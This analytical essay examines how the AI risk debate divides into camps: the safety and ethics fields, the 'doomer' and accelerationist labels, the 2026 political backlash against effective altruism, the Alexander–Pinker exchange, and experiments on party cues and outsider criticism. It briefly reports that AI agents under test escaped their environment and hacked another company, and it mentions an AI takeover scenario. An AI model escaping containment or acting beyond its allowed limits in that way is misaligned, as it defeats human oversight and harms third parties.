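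People worried about extinction argue in turn that present harms are minor by comparison. Asked about harms such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". A LessWrong post, *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, lists similar retorts: extinction would affect everyone, it is more urgent, and present harms already have laws to deal with them. The post nevertheless accepts that focusing on extinction does distract from present harms, because people have only so much attention to give to AI.

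Whether a possible AI catastrophe outweighs the harm AI does now depends on how likely it is. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would outweigh almost any present harm. If the chance is effectively zero, so are the expected deaths. Even if the two sides agreed on the probability, they might still disagree, because they also weigh harms differently. Bristow and colleagues associate the safety side with protecting the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, and the ethics side with prioritizing those who are already worst off. It doesn't follow from either position that working on one problem takes resources from the other.

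*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people less concerned about present harms. Its three online experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read five headlines with opening lines, all about AI catastrophes, all about present harms, or all about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent.

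Participants in the first study rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The third study used all three measures.

In Hoes and Gilardi's studies, headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the first study, ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing statistical significance after adjustment for multiple tests. This is the paper's best evidence for distraction, but the larger third study did not reproduce it. The estimate there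 was a rise of 0.11 points, and the margin of error allows for a fall of only about 0.2. Participants in the third study also considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments count against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or disinformation. They are much weaker evidence about funding or lawmakers' attention. Survey respondents can rate both kinds of risk highly, but foundations have limited money and committees have limited time for hearings. Because the control group read nothing, the experiments also didn't test what happens when an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about surveillance. Participants were members of the public who answered after one short exposure, and months of coverage might affect a legislator differently. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes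 was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### How separate are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if its keywords all came from one list, and as mixed if they came from both. Fewer than 10% were mixed. They then mapped which authors had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

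The study's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. That figure comes from sorting authors into two categories, but the study also classified 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network as mixed because their papers contained keywords from both lists. How insular the fields look therefore depends a good deal on how one counts people who work on both.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors account for 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people write with many others. Chains of up to five co-authorships linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random,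 which is clearer evidence of separation.

These numbers don't measure hostility. Researchers who study heart disease seldom write papers with those who study road accidents, but nobody takes this as a sign of conflict. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the argument about distraction underlies the separation, but they did not test this, and differences in training, conferences and funding could produce the same pattern. Political scientists call growing dislike between groups affective polarisation, whether or not the groups' positions have moved apart. Evidence of it has to come from how people treat each other, and for AI researchers that evidence is mostly anecdotes like those Bristow and colleagues collected. Bristow and colleagues think that news outlets and social media exaggerate the conflict, and worry that people will start to conform to the stereotypes.

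They also think the stereotypes are inaccurate. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing algorithm is not a safety problem for the people it targets, and "ethics" is an odd name for one side when longtermism is also a position in moral philosophy. Open-source developers, security specialists and people in poorer countries have concerns that neither label covers. People in both camps distrust technology companies' commitment to responsible AI, want stronger regulation and support many of the same proposals. Several attempts at reconciliation have started from this common ground, although some researchers reject the idea of reconciliation.

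### A debate with three sides

*The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* proposed replacing the two camps with three. "Realists" worry about what powerful people will do with AI, "doomers" fear that AI itself will end the world, and "boosters" fear that regulation and panic will deprive humanity of AI's benefits. The paper argued that two of these groups line up against the third on almost any question.

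The main example was the 2023 Munk Debate, where LeCun and Mitchell argued on the same side. The author found both convincing but could not reconcile their arguments, which made more sense once LeCun was seen as a booster and Mitchell as a realist. The author expected that realists and doomers would have united against boosters if the organisers had asked whether overregulation was a greater danger than underregulation, and that realists would have been alone if the question had been whether AGI was likely within five years.

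On this account, the safety and ethics camps appear opposed mainly when the question is about extinction. But people who agree that AI needs regulation may still disagree about a particular law. The author expected realists to welcome the European Union's AI Act as an imperfect start, and doomers to complain that it addressed the easier problems and left out the main one.

Readers on LessWrong also found problems with the three groups. One objected that the label "realist" prejudged the argument in that group's favour. Another pointed out that Bengio worried about both extinction and the abuse of power, and that the heads of the leading AI companies fitted none of the groups. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all warned that the technology they were building posed an existential risk. The author agreed that this position differed from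 both the doomers' and the boosters', and wondered whether the scheme should have a fourth group.

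## How are "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as labels?

A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe, and an "accelerationist" is someone who wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible. "Doomer" is usually a hostile label, though the LessWrong post with the three-way scheme used it as a neutral name for one of its groups. Some people call themselves by one of these names, but opponents apply both much more widely. By September 2026, the White House had joined the dispute.

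### Where the labels came from

In the 2000s, "doomer" was internet slang for people who expected civilisation to collapse when oil ran short. Around 2018 it became the name of a meme about a gloomy young man who has given up on the future, and in about 2022 people began using it in debates about AI. That April, Yudkowsky published a half-joking post proposing that humanity, which he thought unlikely to survive AI, should aim for "death with dignity". The word describes a temperament as well as a forecast, because it suggests that the person would predict the end of the world regardless of the evidence.

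"Accelerationism" also began as a criticism. The British theorist Benjamin Noys used it around 2010 for thinkers who wanted to push capitalism to its breaking point instead of resisting it, and some people later called themselves accelerationists. In 2022 a few pseudonymous Twitter users founded "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on "effective altruism". The best known of them, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist with an AI hardware company. Supporters added "e/acc" to their profile names, so readers knew which side an account was on before reading its arguments. They called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists.

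The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote the best-known text on this side, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in October 2023. In a section called "The Enemy", he says the enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He then describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has gone on for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". He thus treats the safety and ethics camps, which were quarrelling with each other that year, as parts of one enemy.

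Andreessen promises to attack only ideas, but he also attacks people. He calls one of the enemies, the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview", "unelected, and unaccountable". Worldviews are not elected, so the complaint must be about the experts. (The pause letter had applied "unelected" to tech leaders.) He also writes that people will die if AI is slowed, and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Readers who favour a delay could dispute the estimate of lives lost, but they would first have to answer a charge of complicity in killing. The manifesto does end by inviting everyone to join, so people in its out-group can still change sides.

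Some people who worry about AI reject the label "doomer", while others accept it. The Canadian advocacy group AIGS rejected it in 2023, saying that people who thought they were doomed would "simply give up" rather than propose better policy. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, accepts it cheerfully. In the notes to *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, he invites listeners aboard the "Doom Train". Other writers use the word to describe their own position or someone else's. The policy analyst Dean Ball subtitled his 2026 essay *2023* "Why I am Not a Doomer", and Hanania, in his account of an email exchange about AI alignment, calls the psychologist Steven Pinker one of "the smartest anti-doomers alive".

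### Labels used by the worried

When Yudkowsky was trying to hasten the Singularity, he used the label "Luddites" for people who wanted to restrict technology. He was later labelled himself in Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, a guide for outsiders that calls him the "godfather of the 'doomer' camp" and describes him as a defector from the optimists.

People who are worried about AI risk still use us-versus-them labels. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, about the events of September 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "the usual suspects are fighting back using the usual tactics". Regular readers know whom he means and what to think of them before he describes any argument. Earlier that year, in *AI #166*, he hoped that people could avoid "politicizing the question" of existential risk, but in the same issue he described a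 political committee that he attributed to OpenAI as playing "a cartoon villain".

"Accelerationist" can be as loose a label as "doomer". Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, apply it to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but has to name its donors). The group opposes much AI regulation, which is a narrower position than wanting AI as fast as possible. They also report that it spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who had co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act.

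Critics who belong to neither side tend to label both. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes a struggle between effective altruists and "the techno-fascist right", then adds that the two groups overlap. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that "boosters" and "doomers" are less distinct than they seem, since both proclaim the technology's power. On this view, their quarrel crowds out people like Emily Bender, who doubt that the technology is so powerful.

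### Slowing down as losing to China

The accelerationist argument with the most political force is roughly that AI is a race between countries, whoever leads it will dominate the world, China will not slow down, and an American slowdown would therefore hand China the lead. People can dispute each of these claims with evidence. The argument becomes us-versus-them framing when somebody adds that anyone who calls for a slowdown must be serving China.

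In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it, and he borrowed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." The essay did not accuse Americans of helping China, but others have since done so. Shapira's notes refer to a May 2026 essay by the journalist Robert Wright, "AI and the New McCarthyism", about lobbyists who portrayed Senator Bernie Sanders, Max Tegmark and the researcher David Krueger as stooges of China. President Trump said that a conspiracy against data centres was helping only China, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026).

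A person can accept much of the race argument without questioning anyone's loyalty. When Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown, he added a caveat about China and supported controls on chip exports. His critics make the serious objection that China has to agree, and Shapira's reading list includes a report that China rejected the proposal. That is a good reason to doubt the plan would work, and it would be equally good if Andreessen had proposed the plan.

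### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Prospect's essay points out that the warning was not new. In July, more than 1,000 laboratory employees had endorsed slowing down. But the public was already uneasy, because that same month AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. Coxon's posts drew 173 million views in under three weeks.

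Coxon criticized the two companies' conduct, but he went further when he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe everyone out before the decade is over. Many of them don't believe this, including Yann LeCun, who has built a great deal of AI. Coxon's sentence presented a divided profession as unanimous, and Prospect complains that journalists accepted it because they assumed that the people making the technology must know best.

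A few days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and eventually for international coordination, including China. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea of pacing development.

Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes posts in which Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He claimed that the people who said AI would destroy the world were the same people who had said it about climate change. He called them "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and wrote that the public would soon learn they worked for people without "the best interests of the United States in mind". This is one of the clearest cases of us-versus-them framing in the dispute. Trump explains the belief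 that AI is dangerous entirely by the kind of people who hold it, and his framing puts any reader who shares that belief on the side of the country's enemies.

His officials settled on a more specific target, effective altruism. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) dated the turn against the movement to that week. Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as "the enemy". Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called their ideology "dangerous", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). A White House memo described the movement as globalist and cult-like, and accused it of preferring to save "shrimp over families",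 a reference to its interest in animal welfare. By 24 September, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) was reporting an effort to make Amodei the face of "doomerism".

Forlini reports that opponents of regulation were using attacks on effective altruists to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it could turn into legislation. She cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, and notes that the movement is mostly male, white and highly educated, which makes it easy to caricature as an out-of-touch elite. But membership of the movement is a poor guide to who wanted a slowdown. Amodei, for example, has distanced himself from it.

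The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, replied in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he had at first taken the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He listed what the movement had done for the poor, including donations that the charity evaluator GiveWell expects to save more than 340,000 lives. That is a fair answer to an attack on the movement's character, but it isn't evidence of whether AI is dangerous. At a conference in October, members tried a different answer. One told the AFP news agency that effective altruism was "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", as Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports.

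Government policy did not follow the rhetoric closely. By mid-October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, had held its first meeting. Hashim and Irwin report that it commissioned a study of AI risks, including loss of control of models, and assigned Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents.

### The critics' case

The conservative newsletter Dossier gave the fullest version of the argument about power behind the insults. It said the real question is who will control AI. It argued that mandatory outside evaluation would impose costs that Anthropic and OpenAI could afford and smaller competitors could not, so the leading companies would have raced ahead in an open market and then made it harder for others to compete. It also argued that the evaluators would come from the same social circle as the companies, and that an international regulator, "a U.N. for AI", would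 take decisions away from American voters. Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest companies were begging for regulation and suggested that safety might be a "Trojan horse".

In a second article, Dossier divides "doomers" into true believers, who would prefer to halt AI, and companies like Anthropic, which also benefit from talk of danger as advertising. Andreessen made the same distinction in June 2023, calling the two groups "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" after the sincere moralists and the profiteers who both gained from the prohibition of alcohol. Dossier concedes that most of the people it calls doomers are sincere, that some safety work addresses real problems, and that nothing about the effort is secret. It still concludes that both groups want to be in charge.

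Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) treats the "trust and safety" teams at social media companies as a precedent for AI safety. It argues that these teams began with misinformation and ended up censoring political opinion, and that some of the same people have moved into AI safety. Its main example of an evaluator with an agenda is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, whose chief executive has argued for open borders. Shyam Sankar of the defence contractor Palantir compared the safety movement to Marxism-Leninism. He wrote that both claim special knowledge of where history is going and conclude that an enlightened few must restrain everyone else for their own good.

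Regulation often does favour large firms, and evaluators who depend on the companies they evaluate have a conflict of interest. Sankar's description would also have fitted Yudkowsky in 1999, when he wanted engineers to settle the biggest questions without consulting the public. It fits the 2026 proposals less well, because many of the people warning about AI wanted legislators to act, which would give voters more say than they have over a private laboratory.

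There is also evidence against the charge that AI companies spread fear to win regulation. Mowshowitz points out that these companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, and that the most worried employees keep resigning so that they can talk about it. A company that wanted to spread fear would presumably let them speak. This is better evidence against a deliberate marketing plan than against the milder claim that Anthropic would benefit from the rules it supports.

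The case becomes us-versus-them framing when it moves from consequences to people's character. Whether evaluation would shut out small companies depends on how a law is written, so Dossier could have argued for exempting them. Instead, it refers to "nefarious, anticompetitive, and authoritarian actors", and in *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* it calls effective altruism a "secular cult". This framing leaves out readers who worry about both monopoly and losing control of AI.

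### Who was behind the backlash?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published by the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston argued that the campaign against doomers was run by interested parties. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, and each spiked right after Coxon resigned.

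Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. He names Leading the Future, the advocacy groups Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, Andreessen's investment firm and the *All-In* podcast. He acknowledges that several of the heaviest posters had no known connection to the industry, and that a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as corporate hype. He also thinks the many well-funded groups trying to spread the warning about AI deserve scepticism. He concludes that the accusation of running an influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

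Johnston's analysis shows that people with a stake in the outcome supplied much of the criticism, but it is weaker evidence that anyone coordinated them. He found the accounts by searching for people who made these attacks, so his sample cannot show how large a part they played in the whole conversation. Either a coordinated push or many people reading the same news would be expected to produce a spike after a post with 173 million views. Johnston did not run the same search on accounts that supported Coxon, which would have shown whether their posts rose and clustered in a similar way.

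Johnston has a stake of his own, as the founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter scrutiny of AI companies and that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, which he wrote with the journalist Taylor Lorenz, links Leading the Future's network to accounts that mocked its opponents. One, called "Doomers are dumb", appeared on X ten days after a nonprofit in that network was founded, and at first posted generic jokes. Around the time the nonprofit began campaigning in public, the account started posting constantly about AI and arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI sceptic who had started posting about AI the same day. If the same people ran both accounts, they had invented a doomer to ridicule.

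### Who pays?

Each side accuses the other of being a front for wealthy interests. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. The most prominent is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. There is little doubt that the donors are few and rich. Election filings cannot confirm the billion-dollar figure, because they omit grants to think tanks and research groups. Even a reliable total for hundreds of organisations would not show how much they spent on persuading the public.

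Leading the Future launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. According to Hashim and Irwin's account of its October 2026 disclosures, it had spent $28.4 million, had a little over $20 million left, and had received nothing in the previous quarter. The money spent and the money left add up to only about half of the announced sum. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested, which may explain part of the gap.

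Innovation Council Action also claimed to have $100 million to spend in support of Trump's AI policy. Almost three months after the announcement, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no spending in federal and state records. The group insisted that reports of its plans were accurate. As a "dark money" nonprofit, it does not have to name its donors.

The safety side uses the same legal form. Public First Action, a nonprofit that lists transparency as its first priority for AI policy, received $20 million from Anthropic on condition that none of it went to influencing federal elections. It then gave at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* infers that this money came from other donors, whom the group declined to name. By June, Public First Action's network had spent more than $13 million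 on the midterm primaries, while Leading the Future had spent more than $22 million. Transformer's publisher has taken money from funders of AI safety work, which makes Transformer's criticism of a safety group more credible and its delight at Leading the Future's troubles less credible.

Critics have found similar gaps elsewhere. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable, an ostensibly grassroots campaign planning student walkouts, offered organisers $2,000 a week and named no donors. One of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area that April where speakers discussed how to tell ordinary people that AI could wipe out humankind. The meeting was not improper, but it shows that the warnings of 2026 were not wholly spontaneous.

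Election ads funded by AI money often used older political labels, and the advertisers appealed to either party's "us" to elect people they expected to be useful. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns for the midterm elections. In Utah, an affiliate of Leading the Future praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. An ad in Texas promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

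### Alexander and Pinker

Steven Pinker had been arguing with AI safety advocates for years before the autumn of 2026. In 2018 he criticised "moaning about doom". Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, thought the two sides should have been much closer than they were, and regretted that safety advocates were turning against Pinker's work. In 2023 Pinker wrote that an "AI-existential-threat" community shared a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with rationalists and effective altruists. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted the passage with approval. By the habit, Pinker meant piling one dubious assumption on another, and anyone can check that criticism against a particular argument, but the words in brackets only give readers a reason to distrust the people.

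In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in an open letter, arguing that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker thinks doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering, independent oversight and human control. He also admitted that he had underestimated language models and had not expected companies to be so reckless. According to Alexander, Pinker apologised for any inadvertent offence but denied making personal attacks, and said he had mostly contributed arguments.

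In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) rejected this. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had never wanted one for that purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". Since duelling was illegal, he wrote, he wanted instead to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and "watch you squirm". He promised to answer the arguments first and then impugn Pinker's honour.

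Pinker's first argument was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extended indefinitely from animals to humans to machines. He held that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still and eventually pass humans. He cited research finding that abilities are correlated in people, in rats and across animal species, and said the same was true of successive AI models. This is a reasonable answer on whether "more intelligent" means anything, but it does not settle whether a more intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone, which is the point Pinker's conclusion depends on.

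Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. He quoted Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 about how far language models would improve, and noted that the models had improved each time. Failed predictions are fair evidence about a forecaster. Alexander's argument was weaker when he attributed Pinker's view to his being "stubborn", which explains a belief by a flaw in the believer. But both that remark and the talk of dishonour concern one man. By the test used here, they are criticism of conduct and insult, and a reader can agree with them without joining a group. The word "doomer" does appear in Alexander's letter, at the start of Pinker's first argument, but it is in square brackets, which suggests that it was Alexander's shorthand for what Pinker was discussing.

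Pinker opened his November reply with Alexander's taunt, "Really? Really?", and wrote that he had "deloped", or deliberately fired wide in a duel. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that 2027, the year its authors had thought most likely, was six weeks away, but adds that their median estimates were later. He then gives Alexander's own estimate of the probability of extinction as between one in five and one in three.

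The label fits Alexander poorly, because those numbers mean he thinks humanity will probably survive. The higher one comes from a post titled "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer". By opening with the massacre, Pinker presents Alexander through the outcome Alexander considers less likely. Pinker promises in his subtitle to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". That distinction is useful for separating positions, because someone can support oversight of AI without expecting extinction, but it is less useful for sorting people. Alexander, for example, wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down, and would belong on both sides.

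## Does dividing an audience persuade it?

Writers who call their opponents "doomers" or "Luddites" are presumably trying to persuade someone. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether parts of this framing persuade people, in experiments on welfare, torture and immigration, but they have seldom tested the framing as a whole. In an us-versus-them message, the writer usually says who holds a view, criticises a group that some readers belong to, and blames that group for a problem. Each of these can move the same reader's opinion in a different direction.

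### Learning who holds a view

Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) is a well-known study of source cues in politics. In the first of its four main experiments, 72 American students with strong political views read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. Some read about a generous plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years and also provided medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. Others read about a harsh plan that paid $250 a month for a lifetime maximum of 18 months, with no food stamps. No real American programme was more generous than the first plan or harsher than the second. The report also said either that 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the plan, or the reverse.

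The students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals gave it 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when they did not. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when they did not. The plan's content mattered so little that liberals gave the harsh version 5.70 when their party backed it, and conservatives gave the generous version 6.13 when theirs did.

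A second experiment, with 54 liberals, confirmed that students cared about the content when the plans had no party labels. They preferred the generous plan, by 4.75 to 3.31. When the report attributed the harsh plan to Democrats and the generous one to Republicans, they preferred the harsh plan, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as the rest.

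Party labels do not seem to persuade people by saving them the trouble of reading. When Cohen tested conservatives, those who saw the labels reported reading just as carefully as those who did not, and remembered about as many details. The fourth experiment suggests that the labels instead changed how people imagined the policy. Liberal students read about a job training programme and wrote an editorial that they believed would inform policymakers. When the report mentioned no party, 76% wrote in favour, but when it said that Democrats opposed the programme, 71% wrote against. Although both groups read the same description of the programme, more than half of the second group described a stingy scheme, offering menial jobs for example, compared with 16% of the first.

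The students did not notice this. On a seven-point scale, those in the fourth experiment rated the influence of party lawmakers at 3.43 for their own opinion, 5.24 for other Democrats at their university, and 5.61 for Republicans. Asking readers whether a label affected them is therefore a poor way to find out. Writers who consider their own views on AI independent and their opponents' views tribal may be making the same mistake.

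These experiments were small, and Cohen selected students with strong views, so they provide little evidence about people who don't take a side. The report also gave both parties' positions together, so students may have been following their own party or reacting against the other one. The experiments therefore don't show whether naming only an opponent would have the same effect. Cohen expects party cues to matter less when people already understand an issue and its moral meaning, as with abortion.

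### Do arguments still work?

Cohen's students seemed to stop weighing the plan itself once they knew where their party stood. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes a much larger experiment in which Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether party loyalty blocks out arguments. In September 2021, more than 5,000 people who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden gave their opinions on policies from a list of 24, including the death penalty, foreign aid and tariffs on Chinese goods. Before answering, they saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither.

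One question was whether the military should be free to use techniques such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. Some Trump voters learned that he supported this, some read a paragraph citing a 2014 Senate report to argue that such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some saw both. Across the 24 issues, learning the leader's position moved people towards it, as in Cohen's experiments. Reading an argument against that position also changed their views, by about as much whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed.

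The 2021 experiment implies that a leader's endorsement does not weaken an opposing argument, because the two effects add together. Suppose the endorsement alone moves a voter half a point up the scale and the argument alone moves the same voter a quarter of a point down. A voter who saw both would end up a quarter of a point higher, still closer to the leader than before. If loyalty shut out the argument, the voter would end up half a point higher. Rand and Tappin conclude in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, that party cues should not deter anyone from trying to persuade the other side, though they expect minds to change "only a little bit at a time".

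Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis with additional checks and got the same result. A statistical mistake is therefore unlikely, but the result might not hold for another sample or set of arguments. Participants in the original study also saw their leader's position without the talking points that partisan media would normally supply. Trump voters who had repeatedly heard arguments that waterboarding works might have been harder to persuade.

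The two sets of results may differ because of how much people already knew about the policy. Cohen invented a welfare plan, so a party's position was a useful clue to what the plan was like, but most people in 2021 already knew what the death penalty was. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested this kind of explanation in two large experiments with American adults. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. The second result fits Cohen's finding that careful readers still followed their party.

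The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) adds that the effect of information varied by issue. Some people may have used the details to judge the policy, and others to work out what their own side would think of it. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* also cites an earlier experiment in which an extensive description of an issue influenced people more than party cues did.

The effects of arguments may also last longer than those of party cues. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* mentions experiments in which newspaper opinion pieces changed readers' attitudes and about half of the change remained up to a month later. Some theories predict that a party cue's influence fades sooner, even when it is larger at first.

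### Criticism from outsiders

A party cue can work without insulting anyone, but us-versus-them messages usually criticise a group. In three experiments reported in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) found that people resented criticism of their group more when it came from an outsider than from a fellow member. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect, and Hornsey later found it among Australians, Queenslanders, Muslims and university students.

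When an outsider criticizes their group, people seem to judge the critic's motives rather than the critic's knowledge, since they regard an outsider's criticism as less constructive. Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, ran three experiments on why people are more defensive when the critic is an outsider. University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004) reports that a foreigner who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness as one who had never been there.

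In one experiment, 827 American students each read an interview in which a speaker criticised the student's own racial or ethnic group. On a seven-point scale of negativity, students rated the remarks 3.88 on average when the speaker was an outsider and 2.97 when the speaker was a fellow member. But students who read the outsider's criticism were no more or less willing to do something about the problem, such as volunteer, than those who read the fellow member's. Rabinovich and Morton (2015) had found that criticism from outsiders was more effective than criticism from insiders at changing people's environmental intentions. People can resent a critic and still act on the criticism, so resentment is weak evidence that a message has failed.

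Dividing an audience may provoke a fight even if it doesn't persuade anyone. In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre gave people individual work to do and a chance to answer criticism of their group. In five experiments, people put rebutting an outsider ahead of finishing their work, even when they had an incentive to finish it. In *Beyond motivated reasoning*, Thürmer and McCrea (2018) found hostile reactions across another five studies, in which people paid more to punish a critic from outside the group than one from inside. An article that attacks a group may therefore draw many replies from members who are defending the group and may have given little thought to the article's argument.

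Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, point out that most of the early experiments had too few participants and relied on answers that had no consequences for them. They ran a larger experiment, registering their predictions in advance, and found the effect again, but it was even larger among bystanders who belonged to neither group. Participants were also more sensitive to criticism of an outside group than to criticism of their own. Both findings fit poorly with social identity theory's explanation, that people are protecting their self-image, and better with a general rule of manners that people should criticise their own group and leave other groups alone.

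*Rules of engagement* reports similar behaviour in three experiments on statements about refugees. People preferred criticism of a group to come from its own members, even when the outside critic belonged to their own group, and they penalised members of their own group for criticising other groups. If this is right, a writer who attacks a group can lose readers who have no connection with it.

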